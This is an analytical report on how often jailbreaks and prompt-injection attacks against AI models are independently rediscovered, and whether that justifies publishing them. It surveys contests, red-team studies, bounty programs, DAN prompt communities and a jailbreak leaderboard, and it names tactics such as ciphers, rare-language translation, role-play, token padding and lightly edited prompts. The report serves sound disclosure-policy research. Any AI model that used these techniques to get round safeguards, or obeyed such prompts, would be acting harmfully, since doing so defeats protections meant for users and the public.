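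Several teams found the same techniques. Schulhoff and colleagues report that in one challenge, multiple teams discovered a two-token input that got the model to reveal the key, but they don't say how many. Another challenge put a slash before every character the entrant typed, which made English almost unreadable to the model. The teams that finished first and third both got around this by writing in Chinese, which conveys more meaning per character. Both say they found their solutions by experimenting, but neither mentions whether it had seen the idea elsewhere. Ideas could have spread on a chat server with more than 20,000 members, where the organizers held office hours.

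In one case, a team clearly got its idea from a rival. ChatGPT kept adding unwanted words after the set phrase, and one team stopped this by padding its prompt with thousands of tokens until the model had no room left to continue. The second-place team had been working out the length of rivals' prompts from the public scores. When it saw a solution of 4,042 tokens, it immediately guessed the trick and had its own version within a couple of hours. The prompt's length was enough of a hint for the team to reproduce the attack, much as a rumor had been enough for people to find the PHP flaws.

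Someone could use the contest's data to count duplicates more carefully. About 560,000 of the prompts came from an anonymous test page, so two identical ones may be from two people or from one person trying twice. But roughly 42,000 came in official submissions, which the dataset links to particular users. Even that count would exaggerate the overlap to expect among criminals, who have little reason to care about a prompt's length, because the contest gave more points for shorter prompts and so everyone was working toward the same few shortest answers.

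A later contest, described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), had more than 500 entrants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Entrants had to plant text that would make an AI agent do something its user hadn't requested. Some agents were protected by published defenses, but entrants weren't told which. Entrants beat every challenge. They submitted 265 successful attacks against one of the defenses and 178 against another, but these are counts of submissions, not of separate techniques or people.

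The results for individuals bear more directly on rediscovery. Nasr and colleagues ran an automated search on 29 of the same scenarios, and it succeeded on 69%. Only three entrants attempted all 29. The crowd as a whole got past every defense, but the best of these three beat only 75% of the scenarios, and the other two did worse than the automated search. The contest supports the claim that somebody in a large enough crowd will find a way through, which is weaker than Zou and colleagues' prediction about "any dedicated team".

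*The Attacker Moves Second* also contains a rediscovery. Nasr, at OpenAI, and Carlini, by then at Anthropic, proposed attacking defenses with a model that learns from its successes and failures. According to the paper's list of contributions, three researchers at Google DeepMind independently suggested a similar idea. Because they all published together, counting papers would show only one discovery.

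### Hired red teamers and bounties

In 2024 the data company Scale AI had experienced red teamers, people who attack a system to test it, try to jailbreak four defended versions of a small open-weight model. Each person had up to 30 minutes and did not see anyone else's attempts. Li, Han and colleagues report in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that the red teamers succeeded on 52% to 88% of 240 harmful requests, depending on the defense. Successful attempts took 13 to 17 minutes on average.

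Two people had almost no opportunity to solve the same request, because a second person took one on only if the first had not fully succeeded or a reviewer had rejected the result. The results are therefore a poor measure of how often independent searchers with the same target rediscover an attack.

The tactics still give a rough measure of overlap. The red teamers labeled each successful jailbreak with one of seven main tactics, such as disguising the harmful words or building up to the request through harmless-looking messages. Based on the published counts, two randomly chosen successes against the same defense had a 21% to 33% chance of using the same tactic, compared with about 14% if all seven tactics had been equally common. But Scale AI had developed the list over dozens of earlier projects and trained all the red teamers in the same way, so they didn't each invent these tactics.

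Bounty programs should be the closest equivalent to the bug databases of Google and Mozilla. OpenAI and Anthropic both run them for jailbreaks that get models to help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how the companies choose who may take part, require non-disclosure agreements and grade the submissions privately. Outsiders therefore can't check how many people sent in the same jailbreak. Anthropic has also opened a channel for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Duplicates are more likely to become visible there, because finders may publish once they have agreed the timing with the company.

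Some companies may not have the records needed to recognize a duplicate report. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the developer of Grok in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses a sample of 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bounty program, testers at the British and American government AI safety institutes, and published papers. Nineteen of the 28 use a cipher to hide the request and the answer. Many of these attackers had evidently settled on the same technique, but researchers had already published cipher attacks in 2023. The sample was also chosen to cover a wide range of realistic attacks, so the proportion may not be typical.

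### Copying in online communities

Most of the similar jailbreaks that people post online are probably copies. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts for *Do Anything Now* from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. They identified 803 accounts that had posted at least one. They grouped the prompts by how many single-character edits would turn one into another, and found 131 families of similar texts.

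The average prompt was 555 tokens long. Two people who have the same idea independently are very unlikely to write several hundred nearly identical words, so prompts in the same family are almost certainly copies or edited versions of each other. If so, the 1,405 prompts came from roughly 131 original texts. An independent rediscovery would more likely appear as a separate family that expresses the same idea in different words.

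Even separate families are often related. The earliest and most widespread family tells ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, for "do anything now", who doesn't have to follow the rules. "DAN" is among the ten most characteristic words in four of the 11 largest families, and "BetterDAN" is in a fifth. The people who wrote those prompts had presumably seen the original or something based on it.

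The dates mainly show how prompt text spreads. The first DAN prompt in the data appeared on one Reddit forum on January 8, 2023, and variants reached other forums and Discord about a month later. On average, a family of prompts reached websites 23 days after it first appeared on Reddit or Discord. One family took much longer to spread beyond Discord, reaching websites after 109 days and Reddit after 142, because its users had asked each other not to post it publicly, where companies might notice.

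Those 109 days measure how long a group kept a text to itself, not how long outsiders would have needed to find the same technique. If someone on Reddit had thought of the technique after a month, their prompt would have been worded differently and placed in a different family.

Copying also keeps a technique in use after a company blocks the exact prompts. When Shen and colleagues tested a version of ChatGPT from November 2023, 71% of the prompts worked less than a tenth of the time. They then changed 10% of the words in the most effective prompts, and the success rate rose from 48% to 86%. A community can produce many working versions of one technique this way without anyone rediscovering it.

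### Plentiful and scarce jailbreaks

How much a rediscovery matters depends on how many other jailbreaks would achieve the same result. A target is dense if many different jailbreaks work on it and sparse if very few do.

Suppose there are 50,000 inputs worth trying on a model, and two searchers each test 1,000 of them at random. If 1,000 of the inputs work, each searcher finds 20 on average. The second searcher has a 2% chance of finding any particular one, so the expected number that both find is

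20 × 20 / 1,000 = 0.4

They have none in common about two times out of three. If only one of the 50,000 inputs works, the second searcher again has a 2% chance of finding it.

| | Dense target | Sparse target |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that work, out of 50,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Chance that the second searcher finds a particular one | 2% | 2% |
| Chance that the second searcher finds any at all | Almost 100% | 2% |

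The rediscovery rate is the same for both targets, but keeping a jailbreak secret protects only the sparse one. On the dense target, the second searcher almost never finds the first searcher's jailbreak, but can use another instead. Blocking all 20 jailbreaks the first searcher found would still leave 980, the same problem Ablon saw with plentiful software flaws.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI companies' safeguards, found large differences of this kind among four leading models in July 2026. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests. Xander Davies, whose team tests the major companies' safeguards, compares one to a reusable recipe in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological,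 radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks.

The team started with 67 building blocks, such as role-play, fake authority and text encodings, and adapted most of them from public sources. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had put together.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
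|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

If the random sample was representative, about 6.3% of all the combinations, or more than six million, work on Grok 4.5. Two attackers who each found 63 of these at random would share an average of 63 × 63 / 6,300,000, or about 0.0006, so they would almost never find the same one.

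They could easily find the same technique, though. Many of the six million differ only in small details, and the experts relied on a small set of effective building blocks. As a result, 77% of their combinations worked on Grok 4.5, about twelve times the rate for random ones. Anyone with similar experience would probably choose many of the same blocks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's summary of the results, notes that a person could find the parts of some working jailbreaks by searching online for about fifteen minutes.

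Working combinations were much rarer for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but some may exist. Finding none in 1,000 random tries is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 0.3%, or 300,000 of the 100 million combinations. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Anyone who finds such a jailbreak has more reason to think that others don't yet have an equivalent than someone who finds one for Grok 4.5.

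### Estimating how many jailbreaks exist

The overlap between two searchers' findings can indicate whether a target has many vulnerabilities or few. Biologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose one searcher finds n₁ jailbreaks, another finds n₂, and m of these are the same. If the second searcher's finds are a random sample of all N that exist, the share that the first searcher also found, m/n₂, should be close to n₁/N. Rearranging gives

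N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

If two searchers find 100 jailbreaks each, with 10 in common, they can estimate the total at about 1,000 by multiplying their two counts and dividing by the number in common. With only 20 finds each, the method hardly works. If the true total is 1,000, they usually have none in common, and the formula would require dividing by zero. A single match would give an estimate of 400, which is far too low.

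The formula also assumes that all jailbreaks are equally easy to find, which is almost certainly false. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 are easy, and each searcher has a 50% chance of finding each easy one but only a 1% chance of finding each of the other 980. Each searcher still finds about 20, but they now have about five in common, nearly all easy. The formula then gives an estimate of about 77, which leaves out most of the hard ones.

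Copying also lowers the estimate, because it adds matches that don't come from independent searching. HackAPrompt's public scores would have had this effect. Dividing up the work raises the estimate. Scale AI's red teamers mostly attempted requests that nobody had yet solved, so they had few chances to match, and the formula would give far too high a number.

The answer also depends on what counts as a match. If two prompts have to be identical, experts attacking Grok 4.5 would have almost no overlap, and the estimate could be in the millions. If they only have to use the same building blocks, it would be far smaller. The set of working jailbreaks also has to stay the same throughout the search. Schulhoff and colleagues found that prompts that had fooled ChatGPT during the contest often failed on a later version, so a search that continues through an update covers two different targets.

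The Android tests of five AI agents allow a rough estimate of the number of software flaws in the apps. The two most successful agents found 14 and 13 of the 19 flaws, so they must have had at least eight in common. The estimate is therefore at most 14 × 13 / 8, or about 23 flaws. But the agents tended to find the same flaws, so this is closer to the number that such agents can find than to the number the apps contain.

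## How the cases compare, and how far preprint dates can be trusted

Contest records show how many people attacked the same target, but rarely when each person found a technique. Papers, emails and blog posts have dates, and nine attacks have dates good enough to compare. For translation attacks, the table pairs Yong's team with Deng's because their attacks share a technique. It leaves out Wang's attack, which belongs to the same class but uses a different technique.

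| Attack | First known find | Next independent find | Lag | Level | Common trigger | Evidence of independence | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack on nonlinear classifiers | Biggio, September 2013 | Szegedy, December 2013 | 3 months between papers | Technique | None shared | Good: different starting points | No |
| Backdoor from mislabeled pictures | Gu, August 2017 | Chen, December 2017 | At most 4 months between papers | Technique | Gradual growth in the use of neural networks | Weak: the second team's word | Only against altered downloads |
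| Prompt injection | Preamble, May 2022 | Goodside, September 2022 | At most 131 days | Technique | Possibly InstructGPT, January 2022 | Fair: probable but unconfirmed | No |
| Data leak through images in ChatGPT | Samoilenko, March 2023 | Rehberger, April 2023 | A few days | Instance | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Fair: the second finder's word | Yes |
| Altered pictures against chat models | Qi, June 22, 2023 | Carlini, June 26, 2023 | 4 days between papers | Technique | Open models that accept pictures, April 2023 | Strong: no time to copy | No |
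| Automated search for jailbreak text | Zou, July 2023 | None on record | Unknown | – | Vicuna, March 2023 | – | Only for published strings |
| Translation into rare languages | Yong, October 3, 2023 | Deng, October 10, 2023 | 6.5 days between papers | Technique | Research published that summer | Strong: no time to copy | Partial |
| Fine-tuning away refusals | Yang, October 4, 2023 | Qi, October 5, 2023 | 1 day between papers | Technique | Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 fine-tuning, summer 2023 | Strong: no time to copy | Partial, and none for downloaded models |
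| Extracting a model's last layer | Carlini, October 2023 (idea in 2020) | Finlayson, by February 19, 2024 | At most 141 days | Technique | None clear; a public tool from November 2023 may have helped the second team | Good: data collection ended before publication | Yes, by raising the cost |

### Short and long lags

Four of the lags are a week or less. In each of those cases, a new model, product or piece of research had come out within about four months before the first find, the attack took few resources to try, and a specialist could grasp the idea at once. The longest delays came when nobody had an obvious target or use in mind. Nine years passed between the first paper on evading spam filters and the gradient attack on nonlinear classifiers, and Carlini's team did not pursue the idea of extracting a model's last layer for three years.

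Prompt injection doesn't fit this pattern. It cost almost nothing to try and takes one sentence to explain, but 131 days passed before anyone else publicly demonstrated it. Perhaps few people were looking for flaws in GPT-3 products in mid-2022.

The pattern may also partly reflect what the dates measure. Three of the four shortest lags are gaps between papers. The two lags that start from a private discovery, those for prompt injection and last-layer extraction, both have upper limits between four and five months. If every team had dated its discovery as carefully as Preamble did, the contrast between short and long lags might be much weaker.

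### What a preprint date records

arXiv puts a date on every paper it posts. *Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017), a set of questions and answers about the site, describes this date as a claim to priority that researchers accept. It is good evidence that the authors had their result by that day, but it gives no hint of how much earlier they had it.

Suppose d is the day on which a team makes a discovery and w is the time it then takes to post a paper. For two teams,

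gap between papers = (d₂ − d₁) + (w₂ − w₁)

The gap between two preprint dates is the true lag between the discoveries plus an error, which is the difference in how long the papers took to write. If attack papers take between one and four months to write, two papers posted four days apart could come from discoveries about three months apart, in either order. An error of that size would hardly matter for papers posted two years apart.

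Model release dates reduce the uncertainty, as they did for the fine-tuning attacks. A dated data collection, like the one Finlayson's team finished in February 2024, also reduces it, because its date doesn't depend on how long the writing took.

Preprint dates also leave out teams whose papers never appeared. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, studied all 36,113 papers submitted to the ICLR conference from 2017 to 2025. The conference rejected 24,900 of them, and by Huang's count 71% of those never appeared on arXiv or in another indexed venue. The true share may be lower, since Huang matched papers by title and could have missed some that were retitled. Still, searching only preprints for duplicate attacks will miss some of the teams that came second.

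### Why the cases don't give a rate

Eight of the nine attacks in the table have a second finder, but most of them are in the table because somebody noticed the duplicate, so 89% is not a rediscovery rate. Herr and colleagues started from a list of serious Chrome flaws and then counted those with a second finder, so their 10.8% is a rate. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show that attacks on models are easier to rediscover than software flaws.

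Nobody has a full list of attacks on machine learning systems. Huang sorted ICLR papers by topic and found 1,000 submissions on adversarial robustness alone, counting both attacks and defenses, which gives some idea of how long such a list would be. Suppose 300 of those submissions announced a new attack. The rediscovery rate would be under 3% if only eight had an independent duplicate, but about a third if another 90 had duplicates that nobody noticed.

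The way duplicates come to light also makes the lags look short. An independent second find nearly always has to come before the first team publishes. Suppose every team publishes S days after its discovery and the hazard rate h is constant. Among attacks that do get a second finder in that time, the average lag is

1/h − S / (exp(hS) − 1)

With S = 120 days, this gives:

| True average wait for a second finder | Attacks with a second finder before publication | Average lag among those |
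|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 28% | 57 days |
| 5 years | 6.4% | 59 days |
| 50 years | 0.7% | 60 days |

The average lag barely changes, even though the attacks in the bottom row are fifty times as hard to find as those in the top row. Short lags would therefore appear whether rediscovery is common or very rare. The middle column differs across the three possibilities, but filling it in requires counting the attacks that nobody else found.

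### What a single lag can show

Prompt injection is the best case to work through, because Preamble recorded a private starting date and then stayed silent. With a constant hazard rate, the chance of waiting longer than t days is exp(−t/m), where m is the true average wait. A 95% interval for m leaves out values that would make a lag of 131 days surprisingly long or surprisingly short:

exp(−131/m) = 0.025 gives m ≈ 36 days

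1 − exp(−131/m) = 0.025 gives m ≈ 5,170 days, or about 14 years

A team considering a 90-day embargo would face a 92% chance of rediscovery during the embargo at one end of this range and a 1.7% chance at the other. The range also depends on who counts as the second finder. If the tweet that raised the idea after ten days counts as a rediscovery, the range is about 3 days to 13 months.

More cases would quickly narrow the estimate. Ten lags averaging 131 days would put the true average between 77 and 273 days. But that calculation assumes the ten cases weren't chosen because they had duplicates, and prompt injection was chosen for that reason.

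### Duplicate discoveries in science

Sociologists and historians have argued about the same problem for a century. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions, including calculus, that more than one person had made independently. Robert Merton later built a theory on such cases. His *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) describes the view that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge has accumulated and enough people are working on the problem.

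Merton also thought that when a discovery had a single finder, others would usually have made it too if it hadn't been published first. Part of the evidence was how much scientists worry about being first, as Brooke explains in the London Review of Books. This closely resembles the inevitable-rediscovery argument and has the same weakness, because nobody can find out how long the rivals would have taken.

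Merton wrote that historians know who made a discovery, but usually not how many others worked on the problem and failed. Without that number, nobody can calculate how many people, and of what ability, are needed to make a solution likely within a given time. Zou and colleagues' prediction about "any dedicated team" lacks the same information.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton gave chance a larger role and treated discovery as mainly a matter of random combinations of ideas. In the simplest chance model, each possible discovery has an average of μ independent finders, and the probability that it has exactly k follows a Poisson distribution:

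P(k) = μᵏ exp(−μ) / k!

If μ = 1, 37% of possible discoveries have no discoverer, 37% have one, and 26% have two or more. A list of duplicates contains only the last group, but we can use the model to estimate the sizes of the other two. It predicts μ/3 triple discoveries for every double one, so a list with three times as many doubles as triples implies that μ is 1. If the model were right and the table of attacks had enough cases, the table might give a rate after all.

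Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, compared the Poisson model with four collections of duplicates: Merton's 264 cases, 1,434 that Simonton gathered over a decade, 880 from a database of protein structures, and 624 that they identified with a language model. All four contained more discoveries with many finders than the model predicts. Herr and colleagues' browser data showed a similar excess of flaws with several duplicates. Since some discoveries are much easier than others, the number of doubles and triples is weak evidence of how many discoveries have only one finder.

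Li and colleagues still conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable. But they drew their cases from 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced earlier work, so the cases are not evidence about ordinary results. Their test for duplicates is also loose, since two papers can qualify if later authors cite each of them in place of the same earlier paper. One of their examples is the structure of DNA, which they say Franklin and Gosling proposed independently of Watson and Crick. Watson had seen one of Franklin's X-ray photographs before completing the model, so the pair would probably fail Ozment's test of independence.

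### Studies that begin with a full list

*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies structural biology, where duplicated work leaves a record. Biologists who work out a protein's structure normally have to deposit it in the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it confidential until they publish. The database therefore shows when two teams finished the same work without seeing each other's results, much as a bug database does during an embargo. The scooped teams were less likely to publish in top journals and received 21% fewer citations.

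In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy uses several sources to estimate how often duplicates occur. They include an earlier draft of Hill and Stein's study, a survey by Hagstrom, a count of new technical terms by Painter and colleagues, and US patent disputes collected by Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds.

| Study | What it starts from | Share with an independent duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom | Current projects of 1,947 academics in 1966 | 1.2% so far, or perhaps 2.5% over a whole project |
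| Hill and Stein | Proteins in the database, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| Painter and colleagues | 3,488 terms new to evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | 5.6%, probably too high |
| Ganguli and colleagues | About 6.3 million successful patent applications | 0.02% |

Painter's figure is probably too high because it can include one author who used the same new term in two papers. The patent figure includes only cases that reached a formal decision about who invented something first.

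Michaël Bikard's "Idea Twins" automated the search for duplicates by looking for pairs of papers that later papers repeatedly cite together in the same brackets. It found 10,927 such pairs in the medical database PubMed, many of them published back to back in the same journal issue. Dividing that number by the roughly 29 million papers in PubMed wouldn't give a rate of duplication because, as Clancy points out, the method can detect a pair only if each paper has at least five citations and the full text of at least three papers citing both is available.

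Clancy uses the rates to estimate how likely an idea is to stay unpublished if its discoverer keeps quiet. If the chance that somebody else publishes it stays at 2 to 3% a year, the chance that nobody does so in 20 years is 54 to 67%. At 10% a year, it is 12%. Clancy thinks the higher rate is plausible for ideas that people can see will be important, because more people will be looking for them. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on proteins with duplicate discoveries received an average of 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. The most popular group of related proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

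An attack on a leading chatbot is probably more like a popular protein than an average one, which would make 2.9% too low a guess. But biologists can see in advance which proteins nobody has solved, whereas an attacker first has to think of the attack. The scientific figures are still a useful corrective to lists of famous duplicates, which would suggest a far higher rate than any of these figures.

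### Duplicates that were not the same discovery

Critics of the 1922 list complained that Ogburn and Thomas had been vague about what counted as the same discovery, according to an article by Bikard in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school magazine. Edison, Swan and Lodygin, for example, all have a claim to the light bulb, but they built different lamps. In the terms used for attacks, the lamps share a class but perhaps not a technique.

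Newer methods also have trouble establishing independence. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, searched citation records for papers that played the same role in later research. Their definition of simultaneous discovery includes both results that different people reached independently and single breakthroughs that the same authors published in several papers. Only the first kind would count as a rediscovery.

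The objection also applies to the table of attacks. For backdoors and the ChatGPT image leak, the only evidence of independence is the second finder's word, and nobody has confirmed that Goodside worked alone. Without those three cases, five duplicates remain. Each pair shares a technique, but the results can differ. Szegedy's team fooled large image networks, which Biggio's team never tried, and only Carlini's team fully extracted the last layer of a commercial model.

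### A sample that would give a rate

Nobody appears to have published a rate of independent rediscovery for attacks on machine learning, or for arXiv papers in general. Huang's study comes closest. It followed Kim and colleagues' method to look for pairs of ICLR papers from the same year that shared no authors but had similar positions in the citation network. Of 483,809 possible pairs, 162 passed the filters, and only four of those were on the same topic.

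Huang concludes that simultaneous discovery is much rarer in AI than in physics. One proposed reason is that preprints spread ideas so fast that a potential second discoverer cites the first instead. Another is that similar papers often share only a benchmark or a predecessor. Both explanations are plausible, but Huang's count is probably far too low. The search included only papers with at least three citations from other ICLR papers, which alone cut the number of pairs from 482,850 to 334. Both papers in a pair also had to be ICLR submissions. Deng's translation paper appeared at ICLR and Yong's at a NeurIPS workshop, so the search would probably have missed this pair.

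The method can also pair papers that don't match. Only one same-topic pair passed Huang's further citation checks, and judging by their titles, the two papers don't report the same discovery. One is about the measurements a robot needs to fit objects together, and the other is a benchmark for safe robot hands.

A better study would start with every attack paper, accepted or rejected, submitted to several conferences with nearby deadlines. ICLR already makes its rejected submissions public. Authors who submit on the same day usually haven't seen each other's papers, so the submissions resemble confidential deposits in the Protein Data Bank. The study would have to exclude papers already public as preprints, because other teams could have read them.

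Comparing so many papers is practical. *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions* (2026) describes how organizers of another large AI conference compared the titles and abstracts of 22,423 submissions, had a language model grade how much pairs of papers overlapped, and flagged 298 pairs. They were looking for duplicate submissions by the same people, so they graded only pairs with an author in common. A study of rediscovery would instead grade pairs with no common author. Readers who didn't know the dates could then decide whether each pair matched as an instance, a technique or a class.

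The researchers would next ask both teams when their attack first worked and whether they had heard about the other one, as Ozment did with Microsoft's bug finders. Experiment logs could support the answers. For each attack, including those without a duplicate, they would record how long it stayed private. The estimate is then

hazard rate ≈ number of rediscoveries / total time the attacks stayed private

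Suppose 200 attacks each stay private for 90 days, except for ten that other teams rediscover, on average, halfway through. The private time adds up to about 48 years, which gives a hazard rate of 0.21 a year and an average wait of nearly five years for an attack to be rediscovered. The 95% interval for the share rediscovered within 90 days would run from about 2% to 9%. With 20 attacks and one rediscovery, it would run from 0.1% to 25%, so the study needs a few hundred attacks to be worth doing.

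A count of conference papers would still miss projects abandoned after another team published first. Hagstrom's survey suggests an easy way to count these, by asking people who work on attacks whether anyone has anticipated their current project. OpenAI and Anthropic could extend the count beyond academics by publishing how many jailbreak reports their bounty programs receive and how many describe a technique someone else had already reported, without revealing the techniques.

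## Whether likely rediscovery justifies publishing an attack

Nobody has yet measured how often independent teams find the same attack on a machine learning system, so a team that has just found one has to decide what to do on thin evidence. Suppose the attack is a jailbreak that works on a leading chatbot. The inevitable-rediscovery argument justifies publishing it only if five premises hold:

1. Other people will find the jailbreak.
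2. They will find it soon.
3. They include people who would misuse it.
4. Publishing it adds little to what those people could do anyway.
5. Publishing it brings defenses that a private report to the vendor would not.

People who argue that likely rediscovery justifies publishing an attack usually state only the first two premises. They also need the last one, because publishing requires a reason even when it does no harm, and a private report might do as much good.

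### Whether other people will find it

*The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) defends papers that describe attacks. It argues that the vulnerability is the flaw in the system, not the particular attack that somebody found. The flaw exists whether or not anyone writes about it, so keeping the attack quiet leaves the flaw for others to discover. The paper draws on a tradition that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works.

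Kerckhoffs was advising people who design systems, and his advice doesn't imply that a flawed system becomes safer once everyone knows about the flaw. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack, and object mainly to relying on that. The existence of a flaw also doesn't mean that someone else will find it. Roughly nine in ten serious software flaws had no recorded second finder before the patch, and flaws differ so much that the average is a poor guide to any one of them.

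A team can better support a claim that rediscovery is likely by asking what a second finder would need. *GitInject* (2026), which describes prompt injections against AI agents that help test and release code on GitHub, calls the weak point "not obscure" because the vulnerable configurations are public and anyone could list them. Readers can check that reasoning, unlike a bare prediction that any dedicated team would succeed.

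### The head start that publication gives away

Anyone who says that others will soon find an attack concedes that at least some of them don't have it yet. Defenders have a head start until those others find it, and publishing the attack ends that head start early.

Let H be the horizon, the period in which the attack matters, for example until the vendor retires the model. With a constant hazard rate h, the chance that nobody else has found the attack by time t is exp(−ht). Adding up those chances over the whole horizon gives the expected head start:

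∫₀ᴴ exp(−ht) dt = (1 − exp(−hH)) / h

RAND's rate of 5.7% a year and the 131-day lag for prompt injection give very different results.

| Horizon | Head start at 5.7% a year | Head start if the average wait is 131 days |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.9 months | 3.2 months |
| 2 years | 23 months | 4.3 months |
| 5 years | 52 months | 4.3 months |

Even with rapid rediscovery, defenders lose about four months when an attack that matters for two years is published. That is longer than the 90 days for which software researchers commonly keep a flaw secret, so anyone who thinks such an embargo is worthwhile has to consider the four-month loss significant too. The speed of rediscovery matters less for an attack that will soon be obsolete, as the top row shows.

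These figures depend on a hazard rate that is very uncertain. A single lag of 131 days is compatible with a true average wait of 36 days to 14 years. Over two years, that range gives a head start of between five weeks and 22 months.

Overconfidence is expensive too. Suppose a team is 80% sure that somebody else will find its attack in exactly a month, and thinks there is a 20% chance that nobody will within two years. The expected head start is

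0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 24 = 5.6 months

Nearly all of it (4.8 months) comes from the possibility that the team is wrong. Publishing may therefore lose a good deal of time even if others will probably find the attack next month.

### Who the other finders are

A second finder does harm only by misusing the attack or by giving it to people who will misuse it. The hazard rate in the formula should therefore exclude anyone who would report the attack privately and otherwise keep it secret. The known second finders of attacks on models were mostly researchers and engineers, although criminals would have left no record.

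The head start therefore depends on how other researchers behave. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examine when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. They ask what rule the whole field should follow, setting aside the idea that others will publish anyway. If every team publishes because it expects others to, that expectation becomes self-fulfilling.

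Suppose the average wait for a second finder is 131 days, and nine finders in ten are researchers. If those researchers all publish, the head start over two years is about four months. If they all report privately instead, only a tenth of the hazard remains, or 0.279 a year, and the head start becomes

(1 − exp(−0.279 × 2)) / 0.279 ≈ 1.53 years

or about 18 months. In this example, most of the lost time results from the habits of researchers and not from the skill of criminals.

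A team acting alone can fairly reply that it doesn't control what other teams do, and its prediction that the attack will be rediscovered may be accurate. But that prediction is a poor basis for the rules of a conference or company, because those rules change what many researchers do at once.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram has been training members to jailbreak models for help with weapons, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in their attacks. These reports are evidence that malicious groups want jailbreaks, but not that they discover them independently. A group that has to teach its members to jailbreak may well depend on techniques that others developed, in which case publication matters to it more than rediscovery does.

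### What publishing adds

Highly skilled attackers might have found the jailbreak without help, and the least skilled can't turn a paper into a working attack. Publication most helps the people in between, whom Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone". The fourth premise is, in effect, that few people are in this zone.

AI tools can both increase and decrease the number of people who could use an attack only if it were published. *Paper2Skill* (2026) describes a system that converts published jailbreak papers into reusable testing tools, and acknowledges that this may make misuse easier. People who could not have followed a paper can now benefit from it. But similar tools may also let more people find an attack without the paper. AI agents have, for example, built better searches for jailbreak text by recombining parts of published methods. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

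Publishing an attack is easier to justify when it is already public than when researchers only expect its rediscovery. *Blind Compliance*, a study from November 2026, compares a well-known jailbreak with the tactics of coercive control and reproduces the jailbreak's text. It defends this on the grounds that such jailbreaks circulate freely in online communities but few people outside them have studied them. Anyone can check this claim more easily than a forecast of rediscovery, because it concerns the present. But it can still overstate how available a jailbreak is, since a text known to one chat group is not yet available to everybody, and a paper may spread it further.

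One more jailbreak adds little when many others work against the same target, but when few others do, it may be the only one attackers have.

Withholding part of the work limits how much a paper helps attackers only if the missing part is hard to replace. In *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), a 70-billion-parameter model wrote jailbreaks over several rounds of conversation, and four of 15 conversations with leading chatbots ended in a successful jailbreak. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the attack prompts but announced the release of the model that writes them. Anyone able to run a model of that size could presumably generate new prompts.

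### Which defenses depend on publication

The fifth premise is well supported in some cases. Hall and colleagues argue that attack papers pressure the designers of a flawed system to fix it and teach everyone else what to avoid. Preamble's private report on prompt injection neither pressured other developers to fix their systems nor taught them what to avoid. But Hall and colleagues also describe a broad consensus among security researchers for disclosure in stages, starting with the vendor and ending with the public, and they don't defend releasing everything immediately.

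Many jailbreak papers contribute much less. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (ICLR Blogposts), Rando (2025) complains that researchers keep raising success rates by a few percentage points on models already known to be vulnerable, often with yet another fictional scenario. Rando argues that these improvements add little, since the field still tests models with the original 2023 search by Zou and colleagues rather than its slightly better successors. Rando still sees value in papers that break a defense its makers call robust or that examine a new kind of product.

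Colleagues gave Rando three replies. The first was that people are bad at judging the importance of their own work, so reviewers should help judge it. The second was that even small advances train researchers and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agreed but still thought that people should pick more promising problems where they can. The third was that the field may be making progress after all. Rando accepted that systems have become harder to break in practice, but credited most of the improvement to closed products with many components, and noted that every system had still been broken in some way.

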